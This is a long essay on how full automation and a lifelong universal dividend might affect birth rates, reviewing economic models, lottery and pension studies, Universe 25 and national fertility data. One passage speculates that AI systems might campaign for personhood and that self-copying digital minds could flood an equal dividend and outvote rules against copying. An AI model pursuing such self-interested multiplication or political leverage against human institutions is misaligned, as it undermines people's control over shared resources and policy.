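Where people have no pensions or savings, they rely on their children in old age. Hannusch and Yum compare a model in which each child supports its parents with one in which parents save for themselves. If parents put equal weight on consumption and children, and have an 80% chance of reaching old age, they spend 64% of their time raising children in the first model and 36% in the second, and births are 44% lower in the second. Public pensions also reduce births, and some models attribute a substantial part of the twentieth century's fall in births to them.

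A lifelong dividend would support people in old age, as a pension does. But rich countries already have pensions, so most of this effect on births has probably already happened there. It would be larger in countries where old people still depend on their children.

Artificial companions could replace partners as well as children. Because most parents raise children as couples, the number of families is limited by whichever sex has fewer people looking for a partner. If 30% of women and 10% of men preferred artificial companions, at most 70% of women could pair up, and each couple would need three children on average for the population to replace itself. More single parents would reduce this effect.

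Parents have also raised children to fill particular roles, such as taking over a farm or a trade. If AI filled those roles, parents might see less reason to have children, just as governments would have less reason to invest in people. However, children could also become cheaper to raise. In the models that Hannusch and Yum review, parents whose wages rise spend more on each child's schooling and have fewer children. If skills earned nothing, parents would lose one reason to pay for expensive schooling and could afford larger families, unless they spent the money competing for status.

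Other changes would favour births more clearly. Many people now postpone children while they train and establish a career, and some then find that they can't conceive. Marc has no career to establish, so he has no need to wait for that reason. Machine childcare would also give everyone an option that only the rich have now. Hannusch and Yum cite research finding that births rise with income among very rich American households, because they can pay others to look after their children.

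Labour-saving technology doesn't always work this way. Economists have used household appliances to explain both the long fall in births, because appliances freed women to take jobs, and the mid-century baby boom, because appliances made family life less work. People in Marc's country wouldn't use the saved time for a job, but they might still use it for something other than children.

### A model with AI and births

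*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) models AI and births together across the whole economy. Households work and raise children when young, then live on their savings when old. They value consumption and children but not leisure. Raising each child takes 19.5% of a household's time and requires no goods. Firms combine labour, ordinary capital and AI capital. Yango assumes AI can replace labour only moderately well, so AI raises wages in the model.

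When Yango makes AI 1% more productive for a while, output rises by about 0.11% and wages by about 0.027%, while births rise only marginally. A similar-sized increase in survival into old age lowers births by about 0.2%, because people save more for retirement. Yango concludes that reducing the time a child takes would do more for births than slowing automation. (A dividend that lasted for life would weaken the link between longevity and births, since people would have less need to save.)

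These results describe a small, temporary improvement in AI, far from full automation. For an economy where AI replaces labour easily, Yango is inconsistent, stating in some places that the effect on births reverses and in another that it fades to almost nothing. The model's own formula for household choices points the other way. With Yango's parameter values, it reduces to

births per household = 1.77 × (1 + dividends / wage),

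where the wage is what a household would earn if it spent all its time working. A higher wage on its own lowers births in this formula, so the small rise in Yango's simulation must come from dividends growing faster than wages, although Yango attributes it to wages. If wages collapsed while dividends held up, as in Marc's country, births would rise steeply. Once dividends reached about 1.9 times the wage, parents would spend all their time on children and have about five.

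Few people would live like that, and the model implies it only because it leaves out leisure. The model also can't show whether births would be above or below replacement. Yango sets the baseline at two children per household, but in the equations each child forms its own household, so the baseline population doubles every generation. The model is most useful for showing that dividends and wages affect births differently, and that assumptions about time largely determine the result.

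### How fast a population would shrink

If births stayed at 1.4 children per woman, each generation would be two thirds the size of the last. The population would fall from eight billion to one million in about 22 generations, or ln(8,000) / ln(1.5). At thirty years per generation, that would take some 670 years.

| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Generations to reach one million | Years |
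|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 58 | 1,750 |
| 1.4 | 67% | 22 | 670 |
| 1.0 | 48% | 12 | 360 |
| 0.7 | 33% | 8 | 250 |

A return to replacement fertility would stop the population decline but not reverse it. If fertility recovered to that level after 150 years at 1.4 children per woman, the population would settle at about 1.05 billion. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) includes scenarios with such recoveries because earlier long-range projections had not quantified them.

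A population of a million is easier to destroy than a larger one. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, worry that low births could leave too few people to survive a disaster that a larger population would withstand. Chance variation in family size is a lesser danger. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* models it by treating the number of children each woman has as random. If family size varies in the same way and women have an average of 1.1 daughters, one woman's female line has about an 82% chance of eventually dying out. For a hundred women, the chance that all their lines die out is less than one in 100 million. Chance variation therefore poses little threat to a population of a million unless births stay below replacement.

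### Whether groups that want children would take over

The table assumes that everyone has the same low birth rate for centuries. In reality, some groups have far more children than others. Suppose one group averages six children per woman. If all the children stayed, the group would nearly triple every generation. Some will leave and adopt the habits of the majority, but the group still grows if it keeps more than 2.1 / 6, or 35%, of its children. A group averaging three children has to keep more than 70%.

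Even a tiny group with large families could prevent extinction. In a hypothetical world of eight billion people, 800,000 belong to a group that averages six children and keeps 80% of them as members. Everyone else, including those who leave the group, averages 1.4 children. The population falls to about 820 million after seven generations and then starts to grow. By the eighth generation, the large-family group is the majority.

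Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, expect a much earlier recovery. Twin and family studies attribute roughly 20% to 40% of the variation in family size in modern societies to genes. Children from large families also make up a larger share of their generation than their parents did of theirs, so if women average two children, the average child grows up in a family of more than two. With the spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, the average child's family has exactly one more child than the average woman has.

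They then assume that 30% of this difference passes to the next generation, so births rise by 0.3 children per woman every thirty years. A population starting at 1.4 would be above replacement within three generations. Adding this effect to the United Nations' projection method raised projected world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and the projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

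The assumption looks too strong. The equations have births in low-fertility countries rising by the same amount every generation without limit. But Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) point out in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that births in developed countries fell over the previous half century. World fertility is now a little above 2, according to Geruso and Spears (2026) in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. That is already close to the level Collins and Page projected for the end of the century.

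Direct comparisons of parents and children also suggest a weaker effect. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that people aged 40 and over have about 4% more children for each additional sibling. For someone who would otherwise have two children, that is 0.08 more children per sibling, roughly a quarter of the effect Collins and Page assume. Collins and Page cite a stronger result from Denmark, where people with at least four siblings made up 8.8% of those born in 1968–69 but had 15.1% of the cohort's births by the end of 1994. However, the cohort was then only about 26 years old, so the gap may partly be because people from large families start having children earlier.

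The stronger the effect, the less the population falls. If births start at 1.4 per woman and rise by 0.3 each generation, the population roughly halves before it stops shrinking. If they rise by 4% each generation, it shrinks for eleven generations and falls by about 90%. Both calculations assume that nothing else pushes births down.

*Correlations in Fertility across Generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) examined that assumption using a model in which people inherit a preference for large or small families from their parents but copy their way of life from those around them. According to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, 80% of the model's population starts with a latent preference for small families. Births stay high until a small-family way of life appears for these people to copy, and then fall quickly. The descendants of people who still prefer large families gradually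 take over, and births recover. In the model, low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing.

Collins and Page accept this condition, and they mention artificial intelligence and very attractive virtual reality among the changes that could upset their forecast. They argue that to do so, a new influence would have to differ in kind from those that people with large families have already resisted, such as contraception and women's employment. Artificial companions and a lifetime of paid leisure probably differ in kind. A period of rapid invention could therefore keep births low for several generations. Selection would work better once invention slowed, because most people would then be descended from people who had children despite the existing temptations.

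Arenberg and colleagues raise a more basic objection. High fertility in one group and some inheritance of family size aren't enough to keep a population from shrinking, because too many children may leave the high-fertility group. In their example, one type of woman averages 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom become the same type. The other type averages 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to the high-fertility type. The population shrinks even though daughters closely resemble their mothers and one type is above replacement.

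The example disproves the claim that selection guarantees growth, but only narrowly. In the long run, this population shrinks by 1.3% a generation, and it would grow if the first type kept 82% of its daughters instead of 80%. The result is weak evidence about a group that averages six children and keeps most of them.

Their stronger evidence is that births are falling in high-fertility groups too. They compared how many children women in different generations had by age thirty in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births. The number fell across generations in 46 of those countries. It also fell in all sixteen groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. If every group falls below replacement, selection can only favour the one that shrinks most slowly.

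For selection to rescue humanity, then, at least one group has to keep its birth rate high for centuries, and its children have to stay in the group. Robin Hanson, an economist who has long worried about falling births, contrasts the two literatures in his Overcoming Bias post *How Long Will Population Fall?*. A co-author of the 2018 paper replied that it was fair to ask whether births would rebound above replacement, and called for more research.

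Scott Alexander is more confident, and calls the claim that underpopulation could cause human extinction "100% false" in Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*. Part of the argument is that a population can shrink by a large percentage and still be large. The projections Alexander uses give China 800 million people in 2100, compared with about 500 million in the early twentieth century, when Westerners feared that Asians were too numerous. Alexander also extrapolates the growth of the Amish, a Christian group with very large families, and finds that they would outnumber ordinary Americans by the year 2250.

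The extrapolation is partly a joke, and it holds only if the Amish keep the same birth rate and lose few members for more than two centuries. Still, a forecast of extinction fails if even one such group survives. Geruso and Spears predict only a long decline, which could happen even if some of these groups survived. They find that lifetime births per woman have not rebounded where they have fallen to low levels. That record covers only a few generations, which is too short for a small group to change the average.

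Alexander mainly argues that technology will transform the world before 2100, and he sees only a 5–10% chance that both AI and genetic engineering fail to do so. This is a good reason to distrust projections for 2300, including the one about the Amish. It reassures Marc less, because the transformation has already happened in his country. Alexander also observes that people can't sensibly fear both a shortage of workers and mass unemployment caused by machines. That answers the usual worry about pensions but doesn't address the objection about reproduction.

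### When births dilute the dividend

A high-fertility group that saved humanity from extinction could also ruin an equal dividend by increasing the number of people who share it. Suppose that 1% of the ten million people in Marc's country belong to a group that averages six children, 80% of whom stay in the group, while everyone else averages 1.4. Assume also that the dividend pool stays at $400 billion a year and that each generation counts as the whole population.

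| Years from the start | Residents | Share in the large-family group | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 million | 1% | $40,000 |
| 90 | 4.5 million | 26% | $88,000 |
| 150 | 9.7 million | 64% | $41,000 |
| 210 | 44.7 million | 73% | $9,000 |

For ninety years, the country seems to have too few births, and its accounts look excellent. If the government responded by promising every future child the new, higher dividend, it would do so just before the number of claimants began to rise rapidly.

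Growth in the pool would help for a time. If the pool grew by 1% a year, the dividend after 210 years would be about $72,000 instead of $9,000. But the large-family group grows by 2.8% a year, so the dividend would eventually fall by a little under 2% a year. To keep up for a thousand years, the pool would have to grow almost a trillionfold, which limits on land and energy would surely prevent.

An extra child's dividend costs each other resident less than half a cent a year, so even a parent who cared only about the country's finances would have little reason to have fewer children.

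Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a basic income would create a new kind of natural selection, in which the rule for who deserves a payment determines who multiplies. Wiblin suggested that some people with no need to work would want very large families, and that everyone else would bear the cost. A universal payment would then probably need limits on reproduction or on which new beings qualify. Duvenaud agreed that unlimited reproduction would be unstable in the long run. He fears that a badly designed rule will become permanent and that everyone must then have as many children as possible to keep their family's share of the wealth.

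Each available limit has a drawback. The country could restrict births, but that would be coercive. It could stop enrolling new claimants, much as Malthus proposed for poor relief, but Marc's children would then have no income in an economy that doesn't need their work. Or it could let families divide their existing shares among their children. Two parents with $40,000 each would leave their six children about $13,000 each, and if every generation did the same, the great-grandchildren would have less than $1,500 each. This would keep other families' shares from being diluted, but it would make children poor because their ancestors had many children.

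The human version of the problem is easier to manage because it develops slowly. Children take nearly twenty years to grow up, and many may want smaller families than their parents did. A government that tracked births would have decades to change the rule, although a growing number of claimants who can vote might oppose the change.

### Minds that can be copied

Wiblin mentioned in passing that people might upload their minds to computers and copy themselves to collect more payments. Digital minds would remove the delay. If one mind copied itself once a day and each copy did the same, there would be more than ten million within 24 days.

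Copying also removes most of the uncertainty about inheritance. Arenberg and colleagues object to the selection argument because children often don't want what their parents wanted. An exact copy, however, starts with all of the original's preferences, including the preference for making copies. If only one digital mind in a thousand copied itself, its descendants would soon make up almost the whole digital population.

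Growth in the pool would no longer protect the dividend either. Suppose that running a digital mind costs $100 a year and that every copy receives an equal dividend. Making another copy is profitable while the dividend is above $100, so copying continues until four billion claimants receive $100 each. If the pool then grows tenfold, so does the number of claimants, and the dividend is still $100, which is enough to run a digital mind but not enough for Marc to live on.

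A rule that made copies split the original's dividend would remove the profit from copying. Two copies would get $20,000 each, and a million would get four cents each. The rule would work only if officials could reliably tell a copy from a new mind, because someone could alter each copy slightly and register it as a separate person.

Excluding digital minds altogether would be easier to administer, but it might not last. In the interview, Wiblin expected some AI systems to campaign for legal personhood and doubted that the most numerous and productive beings could be denied it for ever. Duvenaud agreed that their exclusion would be unstable. If digital minds gained personhood under a law that gave every person an equal dividend, they could all claim it at once. Marc's country would need a rule for copies before it granted personhood, because afterwards the copies might have enough votes to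 block one.

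## Experiments on money, plenty and births

Theory leaves open whether births in Marc's country would rise or fall. Comparing rich families with poor ones can't settle the question, because people who want many children may also choose different jobs, partners and towns. Better evidence comes from events that changed people's money or security for reasons unrelated to how many children they wanted, such as a lottery draw, a new pension law or a factory closure.

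### Lottery winners

A lottery prize makes people richer without changing their hourly wage, so it isolates the income effect in Becker's model. In *Fortunate Families?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) followed about 77,000 Swedish players aged 18 to 44. They sorted the players into groups within which only chance decided the size of the prize, such as people with the same number of tickets in the same draw, and counted later births in the population register. About 90% of the players won little or nothing, so most of the information comes from the large prizes. These included 545 of at least a million kronor (about $140,000), more than five years of disposable income for a typical Swedish adult.

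For every million kronor they won, players had 0.012 more children within two years, 0.029 more within five and 0.033 more within ten. The ten-year figure is about 8% of the 0.39 children the average player had in that time. It is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from zero to 0.07.

Men seem to account for most of the effect. Ten years after the win, male winners had 0.056 more children per million kronor (interval 0.003 to 0.109), a rise of 14%. The effect on women was positive but too small to distinguish from zero, and the difference between the sexes could be due to chance. A million kronor also raised unmarried men's chance of marrying within five years from about 15% to 20%, and Cesarini and colleagues estimate that marriage explains 20% to 40% of the men's additional births. Age may explain some of the rest, since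 the gap between the sexes was widest among winners over 35, and men can still start a family at 42, when many women no longer can. Married women who won a million kronor were nearly twice as likely to divorce within two years, though their ten-year risk hardly changed.

American lottery winners responded differently. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility* (Bulman, Goodman and Isen, 2025) used federal tax records to follow more than 888,000 people aged 25 to 44 who won at least $1,000 in a state lottery between 2000 and 2019. It compared winners of large and small prizes before and after the win, and used people who would win six years later to remove other differences between the groups. After five years, each $100,000 had added 0.0007 children per winner, with an interval from −0.009 to 0.010. Single men and single women both became more likely to marry, but neither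 sex had clearly more children. Bulman and colleagues still found no difference between the sexes when they used a range of prizes similar to the Swedish study's, so they suspect that the two countries' laws and customs explain the contrast.

The largest American prizes are the most relevant to Marc, because $40,000 a year for fifty years is worth about $1.3 million today at 2% interest. Winners of more than $1 million had an average of 0.07 more children after five years, but only 815 people won that much, and the confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.15.

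The evidence for an increase in births is clearer in Taiwan. Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025) found that a prize of NT$5 million, roughly $160,000, added 0.06 children on average. Most of the effect came from childless people having a first child, and about 29% of the effect came through marriage. Winners who already had children tended to spend more on them instead, for example by buying a home near better schools or paying for study abroad.

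Cesarini and colleagues put the three countries' results on one scale, using an earlier version of the Taiwanese study.

| Country | Added children per winner within five years, per $100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.021 | 0.003 to 0.039 |
| Taiwan | 0.014 | 0.006 to 0.021 |
| United States | 0.001 | −0.009 to 0.010 |
| Combined | 0.010 | 0.004 to 0.015 |

These estimates differ by slightly more than chance would usually produce, so the average may combine two countries where money affects births with one where it hardly does. The latest Taiwanese result appears to imply a larger effect per dollar than the one in the table.

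Cesarini and colleagues also describe an 1832 lottery in which the state of Georgia gave away land. Winners received a plot worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's pay and had 0.18 more children than losers. The difference lasted for all 18 years that researchers could follow. But children could work on a farm, so land may have raised births in a way that cash would not.

The modern effects are small compared with the shortfall in births in many rich countries. Going from 1.4 births per woman to replacement level requires a 50% rise. If the ten-year Swedish effect held over a lifetime, giving everyone a million kronor would raise births per woman from 1.4 to about 1.5.

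### Earlier births and more births

In the first year after a win, each $100,000 made childless Americans 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a baby, a rise of one fifth from their usual rate of about 4.5% a year. But the effect vanished in later years, and after five years these winners had 0.005 more children per $100,000, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the extra babies born in the first year were apparently ones the winners would have had later anyway.

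Demographers call a change in the timing of births a tempo effect and a change in the lifetime number of children a quantum effect. In a hypothetical town, 100 women turn 30 every year and each has one child at that age. A new payment then lets women have their child at 29. In the first year, the 29-year-olds and the 30-year-olds all give birth, so births double to 200. Births return to 100 the next year, and every woman still has one child, so the payment had only a tempo effect.

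Gradual changes in when women have children are harder to notice. If the average age at which women give birth falls by a tenth of a year every year, the total fertility rate will be about 10% higher than the average number of children women eventually have. To tell whether women are having more children or only having them earlier, researchers must either wait until the women are about 45 or make assumptions about how many children they will have later. Five years is too short to be sure whether a winner aged 25 will end up with more children.

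More than half of the births that Americans brought forward coincided with a marriage. The new parents were also unusually likely to be neither working nor studying, so the money seems to have let them stay home with a baby. Marc would have that time from the start, so he might have children earlier without having more of them.

Alaska's dividend resembles Marc's more closely than a lottery prize does. *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility* (Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly, 2020) compared Alaska with a mix of other states, weighted to match Alaska's earlier record. It found more births, and shorter gaps between them, after payments began in 1982. In the published version, births were about 13% above the expected level up to 1988, and only women over 20 had more children.

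That is a surprisingly large response to a small payment. After a first payment of $1,000, the dividend was between about $330 and $830 a year until 1988, while it took $140,000 to produce a five-year rise of 14% among the Swedish players. Yonzan and colleagues point out that infants also received the dividend, so each baby brought the family another payment every year, which may partly explain the difference. Alaska had also just abolished its income tax and was in the middle of an oil boom, and a mix of other states can't fully reproduce those conditions.

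Luo and Zhou (2026), in *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation*, tried to separate earlier births from additional ones. Using survey data from 1976 to 2025, they estimated how much births in Alaska differed from those in the rest of the country for women of each generation at each age. They then split each difference into a part that is the same for a generation at every age, which they count as a change in lifetime births, and a part that is the same for an age in every generation, which they count as a change in timing.

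By this method, the dividend raised the probability that a woman in her early twenties would give birth by about 1.7 percentage points and lowered it at older ages. It also added about 0.1 lifetime births per woman in the early generations, with the largest gains among women born in the late 1960s. For women now starting families, the projected gain is close to zero. The method assumes that timing shifted equally in every generation. A test found no evidence against this assumption, but the two parts together explain only about half of the variation, so the estimate of 0.1 is rough.

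In *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility*, Cowan and Douds (2022) estimate that two average Alaska dividends, compared with two of the smallest, raise births from 80.0 to 86.5 per 1,000 women of childbearing age. The rise comes one to two years after payment and is largest for first births, whose timing also changed among the American lottery winners. It may therefore be weak evidence of how many children families eventually have.

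Singh, Gemmill and Bruckner (2023), in *Casino-based cash transfers and fertility among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians*, tested whether conceptions rose after any of the twenty months with casino payments. They studied 2,933 births to Cherokee women from conceptions between 1990 and 2006, and used births to white women in the same counties to remove local and seasonal patterns. Cherokee women aged 20 or over together averaged 9.4 conceptions a month that led to a birth. There were 1.7 more than expected one month after a payment (p = 0.03) and 1.6 more three months after (p = 0.04), mainly among women having their first child. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if payments had no effect.) Women under 20 showed no change.

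Singh and colleagues checked four months for each of two age groups, so at least one of these results could easily be chance. Even if both are real, they may only show that some couples conceived in January instead of April, which would raise January's count without making families larger. The tribe also held children's payments in trust until the children finished school or turned 21, so a baby did not bring its parents extra cash as it did in Alaska.

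### Trials of a guaranteed income

Guaranteed-income trials should be cleaner tests, because researchers can choose the recipients at random, but most are too small or too short to show much about births. OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from 2020, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. If participants would otherwise have averaged 0.2 births over that period, the trial could reliably detect only a change of nearly 25% or more. The lottery results suggest that the effect of $36,000, the total each person in the first group received, is far smaller.

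Between 1968 and 1982 the United States ran four trials of a negative income tax, which tops up poor families' incomes and shrinks the top-up as they earn more. The largest, in Seattle and Denver, enrolled about 4,800 families, mostly for three or five years. Researchers argued for years about whether the payments increased divorce, but the trials did not settle how they affected births. The end dates also made births harder to study, because a couple who wanted another child had a reason to have it while the money lasted.

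In a Canadian trial in the mid-1970s, every family in the town of Dauphin, Manitoba, could claim a guaranteed minimum income if its earnings fell low enough. The economist Evelyn Forget later compared residents' health records with those of similar people elsewhere and found no increase in births.

Cash can also delay births. In Malawi, the economists Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler found that teenage girls whose families received money without conditions were less likely to marry or become pregnant during a two-year trial. Most of the difference had disappeared two years after the payments ended. The girls seem to have used the money to postpone marriage and pregnancy, whereas the American lottery winners used theirs to have children sooner. Anyone who followed either group only briefly would have mistaken a change in timing for a lasting change in births.

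### Pensions

The largest effect on lifetime births in any of these studies was a decrease after a pension reform in Brazil. In 1991 the government extended the pension system to many more rural workers and made it more generous, more than tripling the value of the pensions they could expect. Danzer and Zyska (2023), in *Pensions and Fertility*, compared changes in births among rural workers with changes among people the reform did not affect. They found that the reform reduced women's probability of having a child by 8% in the short run and completed family size by 1.3 children within twenty years.

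These two figures are hard to reconcile unless the effect grew over time. For a woman who would otherwise have had five children, 8% fewer births means only 0.4 fewer children. Couples may have adjusted gradually as they saw older neighbours collect pensions, or other changes in rural Brazil, such as better schooling and contraception, may explain part of the long-run fall.

The pattern across families fits the idea that parents have children partly for support in old age. The response was strongest among older women, women who already had several children, and mothers with sons, who may have expected their sons to support them. Results were similar in Namibia, which removed differences in pensions between regions and ethnic groups in the 1990s. Rossi and Godard studied this reform in *The Old-Age Security Motive for Fertility* and found that pensions substantially reduced births, especially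 late in women's childbearing years.

Both results suggest that a lifelong dividend would lower births where old people still depend on their children. But the Brazilian reform mainly reduced later births in large families, so it is weak evidence about whether financially secure people would stop at one child or have none.

### Losing a job

People who lose their jobs have less money and more time, and these changes could push births in opposite directions. In *Clash of career and family*, Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer compared Austrian women whose workplaces closed with similar women who kept their jobs. A closure affects every employee, not just women who were already planning to leave work and start a family. The women whose workplaces closed had 5% to 10% fewer births over both three and six years, and white-collar women accounted for most of the difference.

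The reason seems to be the loss of a career job rather than the loss of income. *Fertility and Economic Instability* (2013), a follow-up by the same economists on white-collar women, separated the effect of losing a career job from that of being unemployed. It found that losing the career job lowered births regardless of whether, or for how long, the woman was then unemployed, while unemployment itself did not lower them. A woman who lost such a job had to establish herself again with a new employer, which would be harder with a baby.

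In 2016, the economists Kristiina Huttunen and Jenni Kellokumpu found a similar pattern among Finnish couples. For every 100 women who lost their jobs, couples had about three fewer children. When a man lost his job, the couple's income fell more than when a woman did, but the number of children did not change.

These findings fit the idea that people postpone having children for their careers, which Marc would not need to do. But if people want to be established in life before they become parents, they may never get there in a country without careers. A secure dividend might serve the same purpose as a career, or people might find other milestones to wait for. The Austrian data can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the women who lost a career could still look for another.

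### Universe 25

People who fear that comfort itself ends reproduction often cite an experiment on mice. In July 1968 John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into a walled enclosure about 2.6 metres square, which he called Universe 25. According to the science magazine Cosmos, it had 256 nesting boxes, enough for 3,840 mice, and abundant food, water and nesting material. There were no predators, and the mice couldn't leave. Most of the figures below come from Calhoun's 1973 paper, *Death Squared*.

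| Date | Mice | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 1968 | 8 | Four pairs enter |
| May 1969 | 620 | Growth slows |
| January 1970 | 2,200 | Population peaks |
| March 1970 | | Last birth of a pup that survives |
| January 1971 | | Last conception, approximately |
| June 1972 | 122 | Only old mice remain |
| Spring 1973 | 0 | Colony dies out |

Some retellings, such as the podcast The Disappearing Spoon, place the extinction in 1972. The history magazine Distillations gives a later date, which fits Calhoun's count of 122 survivors in June 1972.

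Breeding failed in stages. Adult males stopped defending nests, and mothers became aggressive and abandoned or killed their young. IFLScience reports that 90% of infants died in some parts of the enclosure. Many of the survivors showed little interest in mating as adults. Calhoun called the males among them "the beautiful ones" because they spent their time eating, sleeping and grooming and had no wounds from fighting.

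Calhoun thought the cause was social. Surplus young mice in the wild move away or die, but in the enclosure they survived and found older mice holding every territory and every place in a group. Young males who tried to win a place were attacked until they gave up, and family life broke down. The next generation grew up without learning to court, mate or raise pups, and so had no successors. Calhoun called the loss of social behaviour a first death that came before the physical one, and saw "no logical reason" why humans could not go extinct in a similar way. When a colleague moved some of the last generation into uncrowded enclosures, they still hardly bred, which supports Calhoun's explanation of the mice's decline.

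Comfort alone can't explain the collapse, because the mice had as much food in 1968, when they bred rapidly, as in 1970, when they stopped. The number of mice had changed, and at its peak there were more than 300 per square metre of floor. An essay in Cabinet (2011) points out that space was the only thing in short supply. But the colony never reached the number its nesting boxes could hold, so a shortage of social roles may have mattered more than a shortage of space. According to the critical essay *Mouse Utopia*, the usual conclusion is that society broke down once mice had filled all the space and all the roles.

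The crowding in Calhoun's experiment is a poor comparison for a country where each generation is a third smaller than the last. His contemporaries took the experiment as a warning about too many births, and the National Library of Medicine (2017) links his film of it to fears of a population explosion at the time. Blocked social roles are a closer parallel, since without jobs, young people in Marc's country might struggle to find a recognised place in society. But people can invent new roles, and a shrinking population would leave more of the old ones vacant.

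The experiment is also weak evidence about mice in general. Calhoun had built earlier enclosures, but the famous result comes from a single colony with eight founders, so inbreeding may have contributed to its extinction. He had no comparison colony with the same food and more room, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment through to extinction. In the 1950s the British researchers Peter Crowcroft and F. P. Rowe found that wild house mice stopped breeding in crowded pens but began again when they could spread into a larger one. Experiments on people have been milder. In the 1970s the psychologist Jonathan Freedman found that crowded rooms did volunteers little harm, but they stayed only a few hours, so his results don't show how growing up in a crowd affects people.

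### If everyone received the money

A lottery prize could have a larger effect than a universal dividend because few people win one. If a prize helps a man marry because it makes him richer than other men, giving every man the same sum would not help any of them. Cesarini and colleagues therefore say their estimates are probably an upper limit if relative wealth is what matters. If couples instead need a certain level of security before they marry, a dividend could help many of them at once.

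Spain's Christmas lottery comes closer to a shared windfall, because its top prizes sometimes all go to one province. Bulman and colleagues report research by Levi Pérez and Álvaro Muñiz, who found that marriages and births rose in the winning provinces and that the effects grew over time. Provincial totals don't show how much each winner received or whether the winners were the ones having children, so they can't be used to measure how strongly people responded to the money.

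In all these studies, people could still earn money by working. Swedish winners worked only slightly less after a win, so most kept their wages, careers and colleagues. The prize gave them more money without changing what an hour of their time was worth to an employer. By contrast, Marc's dividend may only replace the wages he would have earned, while the value of his working time falls to nearly nothing. None of the lotteries, dividends or trials tested that change. The job-loss studies came closest, but they covered only people who expected to work again.

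The surrounding culture also stayed the same. Someone who won a million kronor in Stockholm still had friends with jobs, dated people with jobs, and saw others having children at the usual ages. If people decide about having children partly by copying those they know, a dividend that changed everyone's life at once could have a much larger effect on births, in either direction, than a prize that changed one household.

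## Births in rich and connected societies

Welfare states, oil money and smartphones have changed life across whole countries, as full automation would in Marc's. But many other things changed at the same time, so national birth rates are much better evidence of how many children people had than of why.

| Place | Children per woman | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2.85 | 2023 |
| Oman | 2.5 | 2023 |
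| Saudi Arabia | 2.3 | 2023 |
| World | 2.2 | 2023 |
| Bahrain | 1.8 | 2023 |
| Qatar | 1.7 | 2023 |
| United States | 1.57 | 2025 |
| Iceland | 1.56 | 2024 |
| Kuwait | 1.5 | 2023 |
| Denmark | 1.47 | 2024 |
| Norway | 1.44 | 2024 |
| Sweden | 1.43 | 2024 |
| Finland | 1.25 | 2024 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.2 | 2023 |
| China | about 1.0 | 2024 |
| South Korea | 0.75 | 2024 |

The Nordic and South Korean rates come from national statistical offices, and those for China and the Gulf states are United Nations estimates. The figures for Israel and the world are World Bank data cited in *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026). The CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026) reports 3,606,400 US births, or 53.1 for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. To Vima reports that the Wall Street Journal calculated the US rate of 1.57 from the CDC's provisional data.

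South Korea's total fertility rate has risen slightly from its low of 0.72 in 2023, and births kept rising in 2025. China's rate is still falling. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reports that China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, the lowest on record, down from about 6.8 in 2024. This suggests that the country's total fertility rate has probably dropped below 0.9.

Very low fertility is no longer limited to rich countries. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, points out that Tokyo has a higher fertility rate than Mexico City, Bogotá or Santiago. Anyone who argues that comfort generally ends reproduction has to explain why births are also collapsing in places that are not especially comfortable.

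Global fertility is now close to the replacement rate, which is slightly higher for the world than for rich countries because more girls die young. The United Nations' 2024 projections, summarised in IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, put the world rate at 2.3 births per woman and the population peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They fitted one model to 236 countries and territories. The Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026) reports that fertility is still trending downward in 219 of them and has clearly levelled off in none. The gap between the two forecasts comes mostly from disagreement about whether the decline in fertility will soon slow.

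After the world's population peaks, small differences in birth rates lead to very different population sizes. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the Austrian research institute IIASA, describes projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In the central scenario, births settle at 1.75 per woman and the population falls to about 4.2 billion. Other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. These figures depend on assumed birth rates, which nobody can forecast for the 2200s.

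### Provision in the Nordic and Gulf states

The Nordic states come closest to looking after people from birth to death while leaving them free to live as they like. Parents get long paid leave, cheap nurseries and an allowance for each child, and people keep their health care if they lose their jobs. Around 2010, many demographers credited these policies with keeping births near replacement. Iceland's fertility rate was then 2.20 children per woman, Sweden's 1.98, Norway's 1.95, and Denmark's and Finland's 1.87. All five rates have since fallen, Finland's by a third, although none of the countries dismantled its welfare state.

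Births might have fallen further without this support. But the Nordic record shows that security, free time for parents and affordable childcare are not enough to keep a modern population at replacement. The record is a less exact test of Marc's situation, because Nordic support is designed for people who work. Leave payments usually depend on previous earnings, so couples have good reason to establish two careers before having a child.

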